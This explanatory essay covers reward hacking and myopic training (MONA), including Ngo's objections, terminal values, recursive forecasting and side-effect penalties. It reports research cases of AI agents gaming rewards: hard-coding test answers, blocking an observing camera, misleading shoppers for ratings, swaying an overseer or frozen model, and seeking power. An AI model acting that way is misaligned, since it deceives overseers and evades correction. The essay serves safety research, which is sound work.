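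Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, checked the released results for neural networks in the camera task, then replaced the exact approval with learned approval. One model predicted how likely an action was to belong to intended behaviour, another predicted how likely it was to belong to hacking, and the approval was the difference between the two predictions.

| Training | Hacked the reward | Behaved as intended |
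|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, Heath's best learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

Heath's agents trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and Heath attributes the low success rate to this. The short training also makes the absence of hacking weak evidence, because an agent that rarely manages the simple task has had little chance to discover the complicated one. Lindner also regards the lack of realistic tests as the main gap in the original study.

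### What approval leaves unrepaired

MONA does not prevent a hack that fits within one step. In the programming task, the model sometimes wrote code that recognised each test input and returned the expected answer, which the researchers discouraged by penalising long code. Lindner notes that companies that train chatbots on ratings of single replies already use something close to MONA. The shopping chatbots that misled customers for a better immediate rating were therefore exploiting the kind of weakness that MONA does not fix.

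Farquhar and colleagues advise designers to use the longest step that an overseer can evaluate accurately, as long as the agent could not do unacceptable harm within it. Lindner gives the example of a research agent that works for an hour, rather than a day, before someone judges its approach. A designer can also let the agent plan over several steps, which usually makes it more capable and gives it more room to hack. This pattern does not always hold, however. Farquhar and colleagues include a small decision problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 and an agent that looks two steps ahead earns −91.

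Another drawback is that the agent will not learn good strategies whose value the overseer cannot see. Farquhar and colleagues cite a move from AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to top players and later proved brilliant. Filan, who follows computer Go, doubts the example because Lee and the commentators took the move seriously once they saw it. An overseer only has to recognise a good move, which is easier than inventing one. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval reflects how well an expert would do from the resulting position, a perfectly trained MONA agent does at least as well as the expert.

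Farquhar and colleagues nevertheless did not recommend MONA for the systems of 2025, which could do only limited harm. They thought better monitoring should come first and intended MONA for later systems whose misbehaviour people could no longer detect reliably.

### Arguments against myopic training

In 2020, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo argued that training agents one step at a time sacrifices a lot of performance for no clear gain in safety. If an agent sends an email, an ordinary trainer can wait and reward it when a good reply arrives, but an overseer who has to approve the email at once must predict the reply. To train an agent on hard tasks with immediate approval, the overseer has to foresee every method the agent should learn.

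Ngo also argued that myopic training need not produce a short-sighted agent. Let $M(s,a)$ be the total score that a myopic agent receives for action $a$ in state $s$. A far-sighted agent behaves in the same way if its reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ is

$$R(s,a,s') = M(s,a) - \gamma \max_{a'} M(s',a')$$

Suppose sealing the valve scores 50 and shipping a crate scores 1, with no discounting. The equivalent far-sighted agent receives $50 - 1 = 49$ for sealing the valve and $1 - 50 = -49$ for shipping a crate while the valve is unsealed, so it seals the valve first, as the short-sighted agent does. If scoring well depends on distant consequences, either kind of training can favour a system that reasons about those consequences.

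Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the true value of the best possible continuation, the MONA agent performs optimally over the whole task. Myopic training therefore need not limit performance. But if the task's reward contains a loophole, the value of the best continuation includes the reward from exploiting it, so approval that matches this value would teach the agent to exploit the loophole.

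The equivalence fails when the agent can interfere with its feedback, as Ngo accepted. If an action at step two would raise every later reward, only a far-sighted agent has a reason to take it. Ngo thought this would matter little in practice, because an agent was unlikely to find such an action by chance during training, and one that searched for it would already have dangerous intentions. Defenders of myopic training reply that its main benefit is to make mistakes in the feedback less dangerous. An agent that plans over many steps will seek out whatever states its reward overvalues, and seizing power helps with almost any such plan. An overseer's mistake about a single action is less likely to lead to catastrophe, because she would have to approve of the steps that led to it.

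Ngo answered that a useful overseer judges actions by the results she expects, and may be misled by what she imagines. For example, an agent might write a novel one paragraph at a time. To judge the first paragraph, the overseer imagines the rest of the book, which includes persuasive propaganda for AI. The imagined propaganda sways her a little, so she rewards the paragraph that leads to it. When Filan put this case to Lindner, Lindner conceded that the best policy under MONA could still hack in this way. He argued that training was unlikely to find such a policy, because it improves a model by small changes and the early steps of a hack usually look odd to an overseer.

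Ngo is right that training with a short horizon does not guarantee a short-sighted system, but his argument is less convincing as evidence that the two methods are equally dangerous. The camera experiment used the same environment reward for both kinds of agent, and only the agent that planned ahead for itself blocked the camera. But the approval came from a known safe policy, so the experiment does not test an overseer whom the agent can influence.

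### Who sets the terminal value

A designer who wants the agent to keep planning over all ten steps can add a terminal value $V$, like the credit for each fish left in the lake. The agent then maximises

$$r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_{10} + V(s_{10})$$

In the warehouse, a credit of 5 for a sound valve makes sealing it worth $9 + 5 = 14$, compared with 10 for leaving it alone.

Someone has to judge at step ten whether the valve is sound. Suppose an inspector accepts any valve with fresh paint on it, and the agent can paint the valve without losing a step. Painting then scores $10 + 5 = 15$. Raising the credit to 500 doesn't help, because the painted valve would receive the 500 too. The agent's score depends on the inspector's estimate at step ten, not on the water that arrives later. If the owner replaces the inspector with a formula written in advance, the agent can't deceive anyone, but it can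 look for states that the formula overvalues.

Another option is to learn the terminal value from people's choices. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) describes a method in which people compare two short stretches of behaviour. It assumes that people judge each stretch by the sum of the rewards along it plus a value for the state where it ends, and it estimates both from their choices. The more common method leaves out the final value and attributes the whole choice to rewards along the way. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, a player must climb a ladder to reach a key. People preferred clips that approached the key, but the common method treated being on the ladder as rewarding in itself, and the trained agent stopped at the top of the ladder.

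*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives a three-state example of how badly rewarding a means to a goal can go wrong. An agent spends most of its time in a common state with reward 0. It can move from there to a stepping stone with reward −1, and then to a goal with a large reward $M$, after which it returns to the common state for a long time. Suppose the designer mistakenly gives the stepping stone a reward of $M/20$ because it leads to the goal. If a full circuit takes about a hundred steps, going to the goal earns roughly $M/100$ per step under the mistaken reward, while staying on the stepping stone earns $M/20$. The agent therefore stays on the stepping stone forever and gets a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible average.

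They prove that the same thing happens in this example however small a share of future value the designer mixes into the reward, if the goal is valuable enough and returning to it takes long enough. They have no general theorem for other environments. The error comes from rewarding a good position repeatedly. A terminal value avoids it by rewarding the position only once, at the end. A one-step agent with accurate approval also avoids it, because it cannot plan to collect the same credit repeatedly and the goal scores higher than the stepping stone.

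### Rewards that wait for the outcome

Trainers could wait until step fourteen and check the basement before reinforcing what the agent did, instead of estimating the damage at step ten. An agent that painted the valve would then score badly. Training with simulated hindsight made the shopping chatbots more honest. For very capable systems, Farquhar and colleagues prefer judging actions by their predicted consequences, because feedback based on outcomes rewards any plan that leads to a good-looking outcome, including plans that take several steps to set up.

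Redwood Research also argues that long-term measurements would let developers direct reward-seeking systems towards goals that nobody can check quickly. But outsiders might find such systems easier to manipulate with distant promises, and gaming a long-term measurement could do more damage than gaming a short-term one. Redwood therefore advises against making long-term measurements the majority of a system's incentives. Carlsmith warns that training on them also makes goals that outlast the episode more likely. Training an agent to care about the aftermath could therefore remove the limit on its ambition that made a short horizon attractive.

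Forecasters face a similar problem with questions that take decades to resolve. In *Creating short term proxies for long term forecasts*, Tereick suggests asking a related question that resolves earlier, so that an organiser can pay for accuracy and give feedback in time. In *Recursive forecasting*, Arun proposes building a chain of such questions for an AI system that cares only about reward it will receive soon. To forecast a November election, developers ask the system in August to predict its September answer, in September to predict its October answer, and in October to predict the winner. They reward each forecast by comparing it with the next one, and the last by comparing it with the result.

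The procedure closely resembles temporal-difference learning, a standard method that adjusts each estimate towards the next one. If the system could predict in August that its October forecast would be wrong, the October version could presumably detect the error too, and would have a reason to correct it. The best answer in August is therefore an honest forecast of the election itself.

Without the last comparison, the system could give any number, as long as it gave the same number each time. Biases can also build up along the chain. If the system adds two percentage points to each of its three forecasts and expects its later versions to do the same, the August forecast will be six points too high. Training on the gaps between forecasts penalises this bias, so it should shrink over time. The system must also believe that developers will make the comparisons, and that nobody else will control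 its reward by then.

Each forecast gives the system a stake in the world only until the next comparison, but the system still has an incentive to make the forecast come true. Arun imagines several AI companies asking the system whether their rivals will remain cautious. It predicts a race, each company speeds up to avoid falling behind, and the forecast comes true because the companies believed it. The danger is greater if the system can also act between forecasts, and greater still if developers use the forecasts to reward a second agent, which may then learn to tamper with the measurements behind them.

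### Penalties for side effects

A terminal value for a sound valve does nothing for a blocked drain that nobody thought of. Krakovna and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, try to cover unforeseen damage by rewarding an agent for leaving the world in a state where it could still carry out many possible later tasks. In the simplest version, which *Be Considerate* (2021) spells out, each state $x$ has a full bonus of

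$$B(x) = \beta\,\big[\,p_1 v_1(x) + p_2 v_2(x) + \dots\,\big]$$

Here $p_1$ is the probability of the first possible task, $v_1(x)$ is how well the best policy could do that task starting from $x$, and $\beta$ sets the size of the bonus. At each step before the end, the agent receives only $(1-\gamma)B(x)$. In the state where the run ends, it receives all of $B(x)$. The factor $1-\gamma$ prevents the error with the stepping stone. An agent that stays in one state for $n$ steps and then ends collects

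$$(1-\gamma)(1 + \gamma + \dots + \gamma^{n-1}) + \gamma^n = 1$$

times the full bonus for that state, whatever $n$ is. It gains nothing by lingering. Without discounting, $\gamma$ is 1 and the whole bonus arrives at the end, as an ordinary terminal value.

The designer still has to choose how far ahead to look. Suppose the valve will burst at step fourteen and flood the basement, and one possible task is to fetch spare parts from there, which takes two steps. An agent starting at step eleven could fetch the parts before the flood, so the bonus is the same whether the valve is sound or corroded. For the bonus to reflect the flood, the designer would have to imagine tasks that begin after step fourteen, with nobody repairing anything in the meantime. Using tasks that begin at step twenty would account for this flood but not for a rack that collapses at step thirty. Looking further ahead accounts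 for more of the damage, but the estimates then depend increasingly on what other people will do.

The bonus also gives the agent a reason to interfere with those people. If the owner plans to brick up a loading bay, some future tasks will become impossible, so the agent gains by hiding the bricks. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare the agent's results with a baseline, meaning what would have happened under some default policy such as doing nothing. In a world without chance events, the penalty for each task comes to

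$$\max(0,\ \gamma^{n'} - \gamma^{n})$$

where $n'$ is the number of steps the task would take after the baseline and $n$ is the number it takes after what the agent did. The owner bricks up the bay in both cases, so the agent pays no penalty. Nor does it gain by making future tasks easier than they would have been, for instance by collecting every key in the building. Krakovna and colleagues prove that, when the agent has no other reward, no policy in such a world beats the baseline.

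The same comparison removes the agent's reason to seal the valve. The basement floods if the agent does nothing, so the baseline already includes the flood and the agent isn't penalized for it. The collapse of the half-bolted rack can be penalized, because the rack would not have collapsed if the agent had never touched it. With this baseline, the method can penalize an agent for damage it causes (if the designer looks far enough ahead) but not for damage it fails to prevent. A baseline in which a caretaker seals the valve would penalize the flood, but it would also make the agent responsible for everything else the caretaker would have done. Krakovna and colleagues leave the choice of baseline open.

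### Whether the overseer's foresight escapes the dilemma

MONA seems to avoid this trade-off, since the agent seals the valve even though the flood itself would not affect its reward. Whether it does in practice depends on how the overseer decides what to approve. Farquhar and colleagues list six methods, roughly from safest to least safe.

| How the overseer sets her approval | Main weakness |
|---|---|
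| She asks whether the action would help her finish the task herself | The agent learns only plans that she could carry out |
| She predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on | The agent loses plans whose point she cannot see |
| She relies on a better forecaster, such as a prediction market | Traders may expect a hack to succeed and not tell her |
| She finishes the task herself, perhaps in a simulator, and scores the result | The agent can nudge her into completing a hack |
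| She lets the agent finish in a simulator and scores the result | The agent can learn any hack that works in the simulator |
| She waits for the real outcome | This is ordinary reinforcement learning |

They expect the second method to be the right one in many cases. They also tested a method close to the fourth, in which a frozen model finished the task and the resulting score became the approval. The agent still optimised only one step, but reward hacking returned because the agent learned to influence the frozen model.

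Filan pointed out that a little more foresight can make an overseer less safe. The engineer won't approve a plan if she has no idea that it will produce a good result, or if she sees that the result will come from cheating. The danger arises when she correctly predicts the result but not how the agent will get it. Suppose the agent proposes hiring a contractor and paying him for every dry reading on the basement meter. The engineer rightly expects dry readings and approves, but the contractor wraps the meter in plastic and the basement floods. Lindner agreed that an overseer who approves whatever will score well reintroduces the outcome reward. He thought this combination of good prediction and poor understanding would be uncommon, but accepted that a prediction market could produce it.

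Relying on the overseer's foresight therefore avoids the dilemma only if she approves actions because she understands why they help. That restriction also limits how much of the aftermath the agent can take care of. If the agent has noticed the corrosion and the engineer hasn't, sealing the valve earns no approval, so the agent ships another crate. It also has no reason to tell her about the valve unless she approves of warnings she can't yet check.
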